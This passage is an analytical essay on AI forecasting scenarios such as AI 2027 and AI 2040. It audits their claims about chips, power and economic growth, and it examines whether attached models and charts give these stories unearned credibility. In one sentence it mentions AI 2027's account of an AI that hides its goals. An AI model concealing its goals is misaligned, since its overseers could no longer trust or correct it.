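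The other new anchor is revenue. The team relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' capability, measured on Epoch AI's index, and guesses the revenue at which coding would be fully automated. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, and the team uses only its judgement to account for these.

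Kokotajlo got much the same date from all three anchors, which made him somewhat more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without first calculating the results. Still, one person chose every input, and the team admits it may have leaned towards what it already believed. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own values.

Overall, the August dates were slightly earlier than April's. Takeoff became somewhat slower because the model now includes the time to retrain an AI after each software improvement. The team also said the forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically possible. If an Automated Coder is late because governments or companies slowed down, that will not count against the forecasts.

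### Grading AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures team has also graded its own story by comparing how far measures such as benchmark scores, compute, revenue and uplift have moved with how far they had moved in the story by the same date. For example, a measure that takes 16 months to reach the level it reached in 12 months in the story is moving at 75 per cent of the story's pace. The team then combines the measures.

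For 2025 the result was about 65 per cent. In August 2026 it was between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on which measures the team included and how it combined them. The rise does not establish that AI progress sped up, because the team had also changed its method. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, left out the leading Chinese company's compute for lack of data, and begun to grade uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public.

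Uplift was well behind the story, and the team now thinks this is partly because uplift in early 2025 was lower than the story assumed. The story was furthest off on public concern about AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the team had chosen. In the story, China had merged its AI projects by mid-2026, but the team found no sign of that. The team judged the section on early 2026, about automating coding, to be very close to what happened.

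At 75 per cent of the story's pace, the team expects an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. The superhuman coder would come later. It arrives about 23 months after publication in the story, which becomes 31 months at 75 per cent of the pace, or November 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, although progress in the story speeds up sharply in 2027. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his forecast forward by one month.

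The story's roughly accurate pace is evidence for its first sixteen months, but much weaker evidence for the timelines equations, because Kokotajlo had picked 2027 before the published model existed. The equations also predicted how time horizons would grow. By December 2025, horizons at an 80 per cent success rate had grown more slowly than the model's central values implied, and that shortfall accounts for about seven months of the move to the later date. titotal has since argued that METR's plain exponential trend has held up, while the predicted acceleration has not appeared.

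Even a good match so far could not have confirmed that doubling times are shrinking. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the curve with shrinking doubling times reaches about 4.5 hours after 16 months, while constant four-month doublings reach 4 hours. That difference is well within measurement error. After 37 months, the first curve reaches ten years of working time and the second less than a month. A faster trend would not confirm this either. Kokotajlo noted that progress on other benchmarks had also sped up since 2024, and he thought the likelier cause was a burst of spending on one kind of training, which companies cannot keep increasing at the same rate.

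The two curves separate clearly only at horizons of weeks and months. Tasks that long are expensive to build and to time with human experts, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would have given up measuring horizons by 2027, when the difference should become obvious.

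## Checking AI scenarios against chips, power and output

Critics don't have to wait for 2027 to check some of a scenario's claims. Whatever an AI turns out to be able to do, it runs on chips that somebody has to make and power, and researchers already count both. An audit converts a story's claims into physical or economic quantities and compares them with what people could supply. It has four steps:

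1. List the claims that depend on something countable.
2. Convert each one to chips, watts, money, workers or output.
3. Find out how much the world could supply by the date in the story. If nobody knows, use the most that anyone has managed before.
4. Work out how far each input would have to move before the claim fails.

A claim that passes by a factor of ten deserves more trust than one that passes by 5 per cent, so the last step is worth doing, though it is easy to skip.

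In *The AI Power Surge*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran a similar check on growth in AI data centres up to 2030. It took three speeds of growth from past investment booms and tested each against finance, hardware and electricity. In the fastest case, companies spend $2.35 trillion in total and add 83.7 gigawatts of demand to the US grid. CSIS judged that the financing was manageable and that the limits on chip production could be overcome.

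### Ten million chips

In an invented story, a country switches on 10 million new AI chips during 2028. Each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so together they need 14 gigawatts. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, has a capacity of 946 megawatts, so the chips would need about fifteen sites of that size. Epoch AI has also described a 1.1-gigawatt site at New Carlisle as the largest known, perhaps because it counted capacity differently. About thirteen sites of that size would be enough.

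New Carlisle cost about $35 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, the invented project costs roughly $445 billion, or 1.5 per cent of US GDP if the country builds it in a year. US spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking had already reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* gives lower figures for two older projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak, and NASA received about 0.8 per cent at the peak of Apollo. These projects are a poor guide to what companies will spend, because governments paid for them and expected no revenue, so exceeding Apollo's share is not a good reason for an auditor to reject the story.

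The story's demand for chips is harder to meet. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025. The story needs more than that in one year. Sales have grown quickly since, so they may still reach that level, but only if they keep growing.

Suppose the country's grid operators can connect 18 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The power claim fails only if each chip draws more than 1.8 kilowatts, 29 per cent above the assumed figure. If they can connect only 12 gigawatts, the claim fails even at the assumed figure. The writer then has much the same choices as in the river example, such as cutting the number of chips to 8.6 million or finding a reason for them to use less power.

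### AI 2027's chips and power

The compute supplement to AI 2027 gives yearly figures for the whole world. Chips are in H100-equivalents.

| End of year | AI chips | Power for AI data centres | Spending during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 15 GW | $400 billion |
| 2026 | 40 million | 29 GW | $600 billion |
| 2027 | 100 million | 62 GW | $1 trillion |

The figures for 2025 were somewhat high. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world had just over 15 million H100-equivalents, which needed a little over 10 gigawatts.

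The stock has to grow about 2.6-fold a year to get from 15 million to 100 million in two years. The world's AI computing power grew by about that factor in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a higher average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes a surge in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in quarterly sales since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year.

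The chip claim therefore barely passes. At 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean assumed, the stock would reach only 76 million by the end of 2027, but it would pass 100 million about four months later, so the story would change little. Reaching 100 million by the end of 2027 is still ambitious compared with the estimate in CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* that data-centre expansion will require 80 to 160 million H100-equivalents by 2030.

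Nobody can settle the power claim yet. On Epoch's January figures, each H100-equivalent needs about 0.67 kilowatts, so 100 million would need 67 gigawatts even if chips became no more efficient. That is close to Dean's 62 gigawatts. At New Carlisle, however, the figure is nearly 1.6 kilowatts, and at that rate 100 million would need about 157 gigawatts. Dean also places 50 of the 62 gigawatts in the United States, which would take more than fifty sites the size of Colossus 2. In a report urging the government to speed up construction, Anthropic said that American AI will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, but that estimate of demand is not evidence that builders can meet it.

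Dean expected the leading AI company's revenue to reach a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2026. By September, OpenAI's reported rate was already close to $70 billion.

On the public record, training runs are behind the schedule in AI 2027. The scenario's first model, Agent-0, takes 10^27 FLOP to train and is finished by May 2025. Agent-2 takes 2 × 10^28 FLOP and is finished by March 2027. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of Agent-0's total. Epoch finds that the compute used in the largest language-model runs grows about fivefold a year. Starting from Grok 4, growth at that rate would reach Agent-2's figure in October 2027, seven months after the date in the story. Companies seldom publish these numbers, so somebody may have done a larger run in private.

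### How many copies the chips could run

By the end of 2027, the story's leading company needs enough hardware to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers. Dean's table lists 600,000 copies, each producing 430 tokens a second. His summary gives about a million copies, each producing 500 words a second, which is more than twice as much text. The supplement's own figures are therefore inconsistent.

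In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many agents the world's chips could run (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). Li and Bye started from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers should ship from 2025 through 2027, because AI chips can't be made without it and it is in short supply. They worked out how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips that memory would equip, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. This gave 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. An agent can work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job, so these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million people.

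The company in AI 2027 has 15 to 20 per cent of the world's chips and runs its AI researchers on 6 per cent of its own chips, or about 1 per cent of the world total. One per cent of Epoch's range is 330,000 to 1.7 million agents, which includes both the 600,000 in Dean's table and the million in his summary.

The summary's larger figure has less room for error. A Russian trade article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that when Epoch tested a related index of chip performance on the model Kimi K3, actual throughput was about half the calculated figure. If the October estimate is too high by the same factor, 1 per cent of it is 165,000 to 855,000 agents. The table's figure would still pass, but the summary's would fail. However, Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, and 1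 per cent of that is 19 million. The size and efficiency of the AI model therefore matter more than any plausible error in the number of chips.

A count of copies also means little without their speed. In Dean's calculations, 1,000 of his imagined 2027 chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Running each copy 30 times faster cuts total output by a factor of about 15. Li and Bye count sessions and hours, so their estimate supports the number of copies in AI 2027 but not the claim that each thinks dozens of times faster than a person. That claim depends on a special chip that Dean designed on paper.

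Counting hardware cannot test whether the copies would be good researchers or how much they would speed up research. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well people or machines can divide the work and combine the results. The progress multipliers in the takeoff supplement, which drive the second half of the story, therefore remain untested.

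There may also be too little paying demand for the available compute. Li and Bye estimate that if a fifth of the world's AI compute served paying users at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But if revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so they conclude that the industry may be heading for a glut of agents. Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, the same work would bring in $200 to $400 billion after a year.

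An auditor who looks only at supply would miss a glut. CSIS assumed "nearly inexhaustible demand" when it estimated chips and power, so it could not have found one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* is more careful. It calls future demand hard to forecast because demand depends on what AI can do and how quickly people adopt it.

### AI 2040 and a two-hundredfold economy

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Without the deal, AI would have taken over all AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed the same year. The deal delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments deliberately enter a standoff in which they could destroy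 one another's computing facilities.

The project recommends this deal but does not expect it to happen. It still presents the deal's effects as predictions, and supports them with supplements on compute, takeoff and economics and an interactive growth model. The project also uses the scenario to test the policy, on the view that many proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. The predictions are conditional on the deal, so nobody will be able to score them if there is no deal by about 2029.

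The most striking prediction is that world GDP will grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. It appears in a footnote, which attributes it to the project's economic model and adds that growth would be higher without the treaty's "severe limits" on AI progress and robot production. A reader quoted the footnote under the *AI 2040* announcement (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) because its wording was "200x orders of magnitude". This was presumably a slip, since the next sentence says the average person's wealth also rises about 200-fold.

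A 200-fold rise in ten years means growth of 70 per cent a year, or a doubling every 16 months. If average income were a round $15,000 in 2030, it would be $3 million in 2040. Halving the growth rate to 35 per cent a year, still about three times the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the 20th century, cuts the ten-year rise to 20-fold.

#### How fast machines could build machines

Moll and Imas's formula for growth when machines do all the work gives a first test. With 3.5 units of capital for each unit of output and 5 per cent depreciation, growth can't exceed about 24 per cent a year, even if people consume nothing. For growth to reach 70 per cent, each machine or building would have to produce at least 2.6 times as much as it does now, or more than five times as much if people consumed half of all output.

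That is more plausible than it sounds, because much equipment stands idle at night and at weekends. A factory that works 50 hours a week could run more than three times as long if robots staffed it, though houses and roads would gain much less.

An economy's von Neumann growth rate is the fastest it can grow by reinvesting everything it makes. Economists can calculate this rate from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Calculated from US tables, an economy in which robots and computers replaced all human labour at today's level of technology would double in about a year, or in about two years if people consumed a moderate share of the output.

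| Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1,000-fold |
| 16 months (AI 2040) | about 200-fold |
| 2 years | 32-fold |

So an economy of self-copying machines could reach AI 2040's figure, but not at moderate rates of saving. The calculation also starts from an economy that robots already run and that makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Today's economy would need several years to reach that state. In *How fast could robot production scale up?*, Epoch AI expects robots that build robots to become crucial eventually, but only once there are a great many capable ones.

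A slow start means the world economy must grow faster later. If it grows by 10 per cent a year until 2033, it must then double every year to be 200 times its original size by 2040. Today's technology could manage about that rate at most, and only with no consumption, yet in the scenario everyone gets richer and governments restrict robot production. The project's model must therefore assume much better technology. That may be right, since AI would have a decade to improve the machines. But the growth then depends on an assumption about future inventions, which an auditor can't compare with any supply.

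Energy is a tighter limit. The world uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. If energy use grew in step with output, it would reach 4,000 terawatts, nearly all of which would end up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 8 watts per square metre, which is close to the extra heating in RCP8.5, even before adding any warming from greenhouse gases. Solar panels would avoid most of the extra heat because they use sunlight that would have warmed the ground. But at 40 watts per square metre, they would have to cover two-thirds of the world's land.

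The claim therefore fails unless each unit of output takes far less energy. A twentyfold improvement would cut the total to 200 terawatts and the area of panels to about 5 million square kilometres. For that, energy use per unit of output would have to fall by 26 per cent a year, compared with 1.3 per cent in the IPCC's A1 storyline. This could happen if most of the new output were software, medicine and advice, but not if people whose incomes had grown 200-fold bought anything like 200 times as much travel and housing.

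#### Pethokoukis's objection

The economics writer James Pethokoukis dismissed the scenario within a week. In *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he adapts a courtroom rule that lets a jury disregard all of a witness's testimony because of one lie. He argues that if a key premise of a scenario is "plainly absurd", readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd. He finds the economic argument weak even if readers accept the technology, so he doubts the policies that the scenario supports.

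He has a point about the parts that depend on growth. The scenario shares out the gains through a Citizen's Dividend, which would be a tenth of the size if the economy grew 20-fold instead of 200-fold. But the case for a treaty doesn't depend on such growth, because two governments that feared losing control of AI would have the same reason to slow down if growth were 5 per cent. An audit is fairer than the courtroom rule because it lets a reader reject one claim and keep another.

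The growth claim is not obviously absurd either. In a review of the economics literature, Trammell and Korinek find that models in which AI lets capital "self-replicate" typically produce faster growth, and faster still if AI also improves technology. Jones and Tonetti give the best reason for doubt, which is that tasks still done by slowly improving human labour hold back everything else. AI 2040's path requires those tasks to almost disappear by the early 2030s.

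RAND compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI can replace them completely, and finds that the second grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, which it presents as an upper bound. Over ten years, 3.8 extra points make an economy about 45 per cent larger, while AI 2040 makes it 200 times larger. Both start from AI that can do people's jobs, so an auditor's choice of which model to use as the limit largely determines the verdict. Keepin found the same problem with the coal ceilings in IIASA's energy model.

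### Feasible and likely

AI 2027 has two endings, one in which humanity dies out and one in which it survives. Both assume the same chips until late 2027, so an auditor would pass both or fail both. Many other stories would also pass, including one in which companies install 100 million chips and most sit idle for lack of customers.

A story is also correct only if all its claims come true. If it depends on five independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five happening is only 33 per cent, even though each one is feasible and likely.

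Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that existing trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could continue to 2030, and that they probably will. The evidence on chips and power supports the first claim. The second also depends on factors other than physical capacity, and Epoch names several, including investors losing confidence, strict regulation and a change in how companies develop AI.

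Past forecasts are a better guide to likelihood, and they give little reason to expect a jump in growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* checked Ray Kurzweil's expectation that computing would push economic growth onto a new path. It found no obvious increase. In the years it examined, US growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Even economists asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The economists may be wrong, since Kurzweil's computers could not do most jobs and none of these economists has seen an economy run by machines. But a writer who wants readers to expect a 200-fold rise has to do more than show that the machines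 could copy themselves fast enough. The writer also has to explain why this forecast should succeed when Kurzweil's failed.

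## Whether a model gives a story authority it has not earned

Few readers of a scenario will work out how many power stations its chips need. They see charts, equations and a long technical appendix, and have to decide how much more to trust the story because of them. The calculations give some support to the story if their results could have led the writers to change it. They add little evidence if the writers chose the inputs to fit what they already believed, though the calculations may still impress people.

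### Guesses that come back as results

Erica Thompson, who studies how people use models, uses "model land" to mean an imaginary place where all of a model's assumptions are true. In *Escape from Model Land* (2022), she argues that modellers enter it easily and find it hard to leave. Weather forecasters can leave by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. Nobody can do that for a scenario of the next 30 years, so someone has to judge how far the model's results apply to the real world. Thompson wants modellers to make that judgement openly and to involve people with different backgrounds and values.

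Andrea Saltelli and colleagues made a related argument in *Nature* in June 2020, when governments were relying on models of COVID-19. Their manifesto, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, warns that making a model more complex can add uncertainty, and that one prominent number can lead people to overlook other explanations. They also want to stop politicians from using a model of their choice to avoid responsibility for a decision.

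AI scenarios are open to this criticism because many of their inputs are guesses. Suppose a forecaster guesses that AI will make research five times as fast. A computer runs the model 10,000 times with random variations around that guess and returns a median date of June 2029, with an 80 per cent interval. The runs show what follows from the guess, but they provide no evidence that five is right. A reader who sees only the date and the interval may think they do provide it. Keepin and Wynne made a similar complaint about the IIASA energy study. Many people who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" did not know that it assumed a coal boom.

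Even without the numbers, a story can still gain unearned authority from its author's former job at OpenAI, or from details so vivid that the events seem to have happened already.

### Numbers that someone can check

A vague prediction is hard to prove wrong. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* had to define that prediction more precisely so that events could confirm or refute it, and then gave it a chance of about 6 per cent. Anthropic's staff could still reply that they had meant something else, which would be harder if they had published a number and a test.

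The AI 2027 team published its simulation code, so titotal could run it, change its inputs and find mistakes within about two months. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi regards this as the system working as it should, because people who post a detailed wrong answer get thoughtful criticism and can then make the model less wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen had long argued that warnings about AI need formal modelling and traditional peer review, and he thought the episode proved him right. Zvi replied that titotal's critique was the peer review.

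titotal's review was careful, but it came after publication, and nobody had raised the same objections earlier. Lifland recalls that the team sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, and that almost none of them looked at it. The team asked the forecasters at FutureSearch mainly for input values, not for an opinion on the equations. titotal had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but decided to review it after it kept spreading and a video about it drew millions of views. If the scenario had been less popular, its errors might have gone uncorrected.

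Publishing numbers also affects what critics discuss. Lifland was surprised that so much of the best criticism concerned the timelines model instead of the story. One reader suggested that the model had more obvious mistakes and that the early dates were the scenario's headline claim. Both may be true, but mistakes are also easier to find in code than in a paragraph about what the Chinese government would do. AI 2027's account of an AI that hides its goals is among its least quantified parts, yet it matters more to the ending than whether coding is automated in 2027 or 2029.

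This is still a good argument for publishing numbers, because the timelines model did improve. But the corrections did not change the date in the story, and people who had already watched the video had no particular reason to look for corrections.

### Supplements as essays

Oliver Habryka thinks much of this criticism misses the point of AI 2027. He considers the story and its expandable explanations the main work, and he sees most of the supplements as helpful essays about some of the intuitions behind it. He wanted critics to argue with the events in the story, and he wondered whether it would have been better to publish no supplements.

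Habryka bases his case on how people forecast complicated things. A forecaster considers politics, business, technology and many special cases at once, and no formal model covers them all. A story limited to what somebody had calculated would have to omit events such as the protests against dams in the World Water Vision. Even turning a measured trend into a forecast takes judgement. Habryka points out that time horizons for writing or graphic design would follow very different curves from METR's, so somebody has to decide which tasks are relevant to automating AI research. In his view, a simple calculation can at most show that the story does not obviously contradict known trends.

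One commenter was skeptical of the timelines model because authors who can choose both the curve and its inputs can find a "trend" to fit almost any story. The commenter saw the model as a summary of what some well-informed people with a good forecasting record believed, which is worth something but less than a plain extrapolation of data. Lifland mostly agreed with this distinction, but added that METR's measurements and RE-Bench gave the model some empirical support.

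Habryka's description also fits some supplements better than others. The team copied the compute figures directly into the story, so the compute forecast was more than an essay. Kokotajlo rejected the claim that the supplements had not generated the story "in any meaningful sense". Habryka, speaking for himself, conceded that parts of the timelines supplement may have seemed too objective. He thought the supplements should ideally have opened with an explanation of their role.

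### How people read AI 2027

The team's own publicity encouraged the reading Habryka objects to. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander told readers about the supplements because many people had missed them, and wrote that they are what "transforms the scenario from cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

Alexander's phrase is fair for the number of chips, which came from research. It is much less fair for the superhuman coder's arrival in March 2027, because the team chose that date before the published timelines model existed. Since Alexander applied the phrase to the whole scenario, a reader could easily assume that every part had the same support. Lifland later acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the research as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He thought the argument mostly held up but could mislead people. Length is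 a poor guide here because 50 pages on chip production would not support a claim about an AI's goals.

titotal took the supplements much as Alexander had presented them. In a passage that *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes, he says that AI 2027 differs from similar short stories because its makers present it as a forecast based on "rigorous modelling and data analysis". He mentions its five research appendices and its simulation code. Another critic reported that most of the people outside AI research with whom they had discussed AI 2027 were extremely surprised to hear how little the models had generated the story. This critic overstated the case, as Kokotajlo's correction shows, and did not say how many people were involved. But the report suggests that some readers had the order of the work wrong.

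Lifland defended the website's front page, which calls the scenario a "best guess" and says that trend extrapolations and wargames informed it. A close reader of that wording would not conclude that a model had produced the plot. But he admitted that the timelines supplement did not say prominently how much it relied on judgement.

Less is known about policymakers. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. It therefore reached the top of the US government, but his remark does not show that he opened any of the supplements, or that the scenario would have affected him less without them. Alexander found that many readers did not know the supplements existed, so most of the scenario's persuasive effect may have come from the story.

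### Experiments with equations and charts

Psychologists have tested whether people trust a text more when it contains something that looks scientific. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each read the abstracts of two real papers, one on food sharing among islanders and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence with an equation to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

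| Field of degree | People | Average extra points for the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect of 4.7 points is modest, since people's ratings of the two abstracts differed by much more than that for other reasons. The medical group is too small to establish whether doctors are unaffected. Reading a lot of research gave no protection, as people who had read over 100 reports favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspected that a lack of mathematical training made people less critical, but he did not test this. This is a single study with one equation, and independent replications are hard to find.

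A better-known study, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink's *Blinded with science*, appeared online in 2014 and in print in 2016. In its first experiment, 61 people read that a new drug cut the share of people who caught a cold from 87 to 47 per cent. Some also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. According to the press release, Newswise's *Blinded by non science*, 96.6 per cent of those who saw the chart believed the drug worked, compared with 67.7 per cent of those who read only the text. The groups were so small that this difference amounted to about nine people. A second experiment, with 56 students, also found more belief among those who saw a chart.

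The third experiment used a chemical formula instead. Spokane Public Radio's *Just seeing charts and graphs makes drug claims more credible* (2014) reports that 57 people took part. According to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science* (2014), those who saw the formula expected the drug to last 5.9 hours, while those who read a description in words expected 3.8 hours.

Tal and Wansink concluded that the charts persuaded people because charts look scientific. But a chart may also help people see how large an effect is. Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts* (2018), repeated the two chart experiments with 623 people and added a test of understanding. They asked participants to imagine 20 people who would otherwise catch a cold and to estimate how many would still catch one after taking the drug. In the first experiment the best answer was 11, because 47 is a little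 over half of 87.

| Replication | People | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Average error with the chart, compared with text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drug cuts colds from 87% to 47% | 123 | No clear effect (87% believed, against 90% with text alone) | 0.65 times |
| 2. Drug cuts colds from 83% to 63% | 164 | No clear effect | 0.91 times |
| 3. As 2, with a clearer test | 176 | No clear effect | 0.78 times |
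| 4. As 3, with Americans only | 160 | Belief fell | 0.97 times |

None of the four replications found that the chart made people believe more. Together, they suggest that it slightly improved understanding and slightly reduced belief, although only the first gave clear evidence of better understanding on its own. The biggest difference from the original study was among people who read only the text. In the second replication, they rated their belief in the drug at 6.5 out of 9, against 4.7 in the original, so a chart had less room to raise it. Dragicevic and Jansen could not explain the difference.

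FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a register of replications, lists their paper as the only attempt to repeat the study and records that attempt as failed. Kosara and Haroz (2018), in *Skipping the Replication Crisis in Visualization*, call the original study deeply flawed and note that other work by one of its authors has been retracted. The original study should therefore carry little weight in an argument about scenarios, even though it seems to fit best.

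Evidence on other scientific-looking details is mixed. *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015), Tal's own account of the research, describes an experiment in which terms such as "angiogenesis inhibitor" made advertisements for shark cartilage more convincing. Brain images once seemed to make articles more persuasive, but a large replication found little or no effect, according to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. The same article reports that photographs do make people more likely to believe trivia, as when a picture of macadamia nuts raises belief in a claim about how the nuts evolved. Several studies have repeated that result, and respect for science can't explain it, because a picture of nuts does not look scientific.

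Even a deliberately misleading chart may not change people's opinions. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) showed people either a normal line chart or one with a shortened vertical axis that exaggerated the rise. The context in which people saw the chart had a significant effect on their opinions of the trend, but the distortion did not.

### What the experiments leave open

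No published experiment seems to have given people the same scenario with and without its model. The nearest well-known test on forecasts examined the effect of the story. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and the other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Adding a plausible cause made the break seem more likely, even without numbers or equations.

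Eriksson's result applies only partly to scenarios. His equation was nonsense, so any rise in the ratings was a mistake. Dean's chip figures carry information, and a reader who finds AI 2027 more plausible after studying them may be right to do so. Eriksson's participants also judged short abstracts for a small fee, while a minister may have advisers who can question the authors. But many people know only that a scenario has supplements and never open them. Their trust would depend on the fact that the supplements exist, and none of these experiments tested that effect.

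Researchers could test this directly by giving one group the story alone, a second the story with its real supplement, and a third the story with a supplement of the same length whose figures do not support it. Each group would then estimate how likely the main events are. If both supplements raised the estimates equally, readers would be responding to the appearance of research, whereas if only the real one did, they would be responding to its content. The researchers should also test understanding, as Dragicevic and Jansen did, because people may believe a forecast more when they understand it better.

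### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to state where each claim came from. AI 2027 could have said near the beginning that its chip figures were calculated, and that the superhuman coder's date and the AI's goals were judgements.

Kokotajlo gave much of this information, but only in an online discussion after critics had asked. Lifland considered adding a disclaimer to the timelines supplement but hesitated, fearing that readers unused to this kind of forecasting would dismiss a model he considered informative. He admitted that he might be rationalising his earlier choice. A commenter replied that leaving the disclaimer out was riskier, because a prominent critique could damage the forecast more than a disclaimer would. The commenter was probably right, and readers need to know how much of a forecast is judgement, even if some then trust it less. Labelling claims by their origin would not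 show whether they are correct, however, since a calculated claim can still be wrong.

Sensitivity tests show how much the result changes when an input changes, but they help only if they vary the assumptions that matter. AI 2027's original timelines simulation varied many inputs from run to run, but on the curve with shrinking doubling times, each doubling always took 10 per cent less time than the last. Before counting any help from AI, reaching Lifland's ten-year time horizon takes about 37 months at 10 per cent, 50 months at 5 per cent and 28 months at 15 per cent. Printing those three results beside the forecast would have shown readers that a nearly arbitrary choice could move the date by almost two years. Saltelli and colleagues recommend varying everything uncertain at once, including the equations.

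A revision history would show whether the model's numbers had moved closer to the story's. The AI Futures Project has published its later changes of forecast and many of its corrections, which is more than most scenario writers do. It hasn't published its private drafts, so outsiders can't tell how often the inputs changed before April 2025. A team could also make the model a test of the story by writing down, before running the model, which result would make them rewrite the story. For example, they might decide to move the plot later if the median came out more than two years after the date in the draft.

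Rival models can show how much a forecast depends on its basic equations, which a single team's tests can miss. AI 2027's timelines supplement displayed forecasts from Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, and FutureSearch's median was 2032, several years after the story's date. Lifland thought this implicitly showed readers how much the inputs mattered. But all three forecasts used the same basic equations, so they could not show how much the results depended on them. A rival model should come from people who would choose different equations. Its results should appear beside the story, since readers may see the single year in AI 2027's title without finding the 2032 forecast in the supplement.
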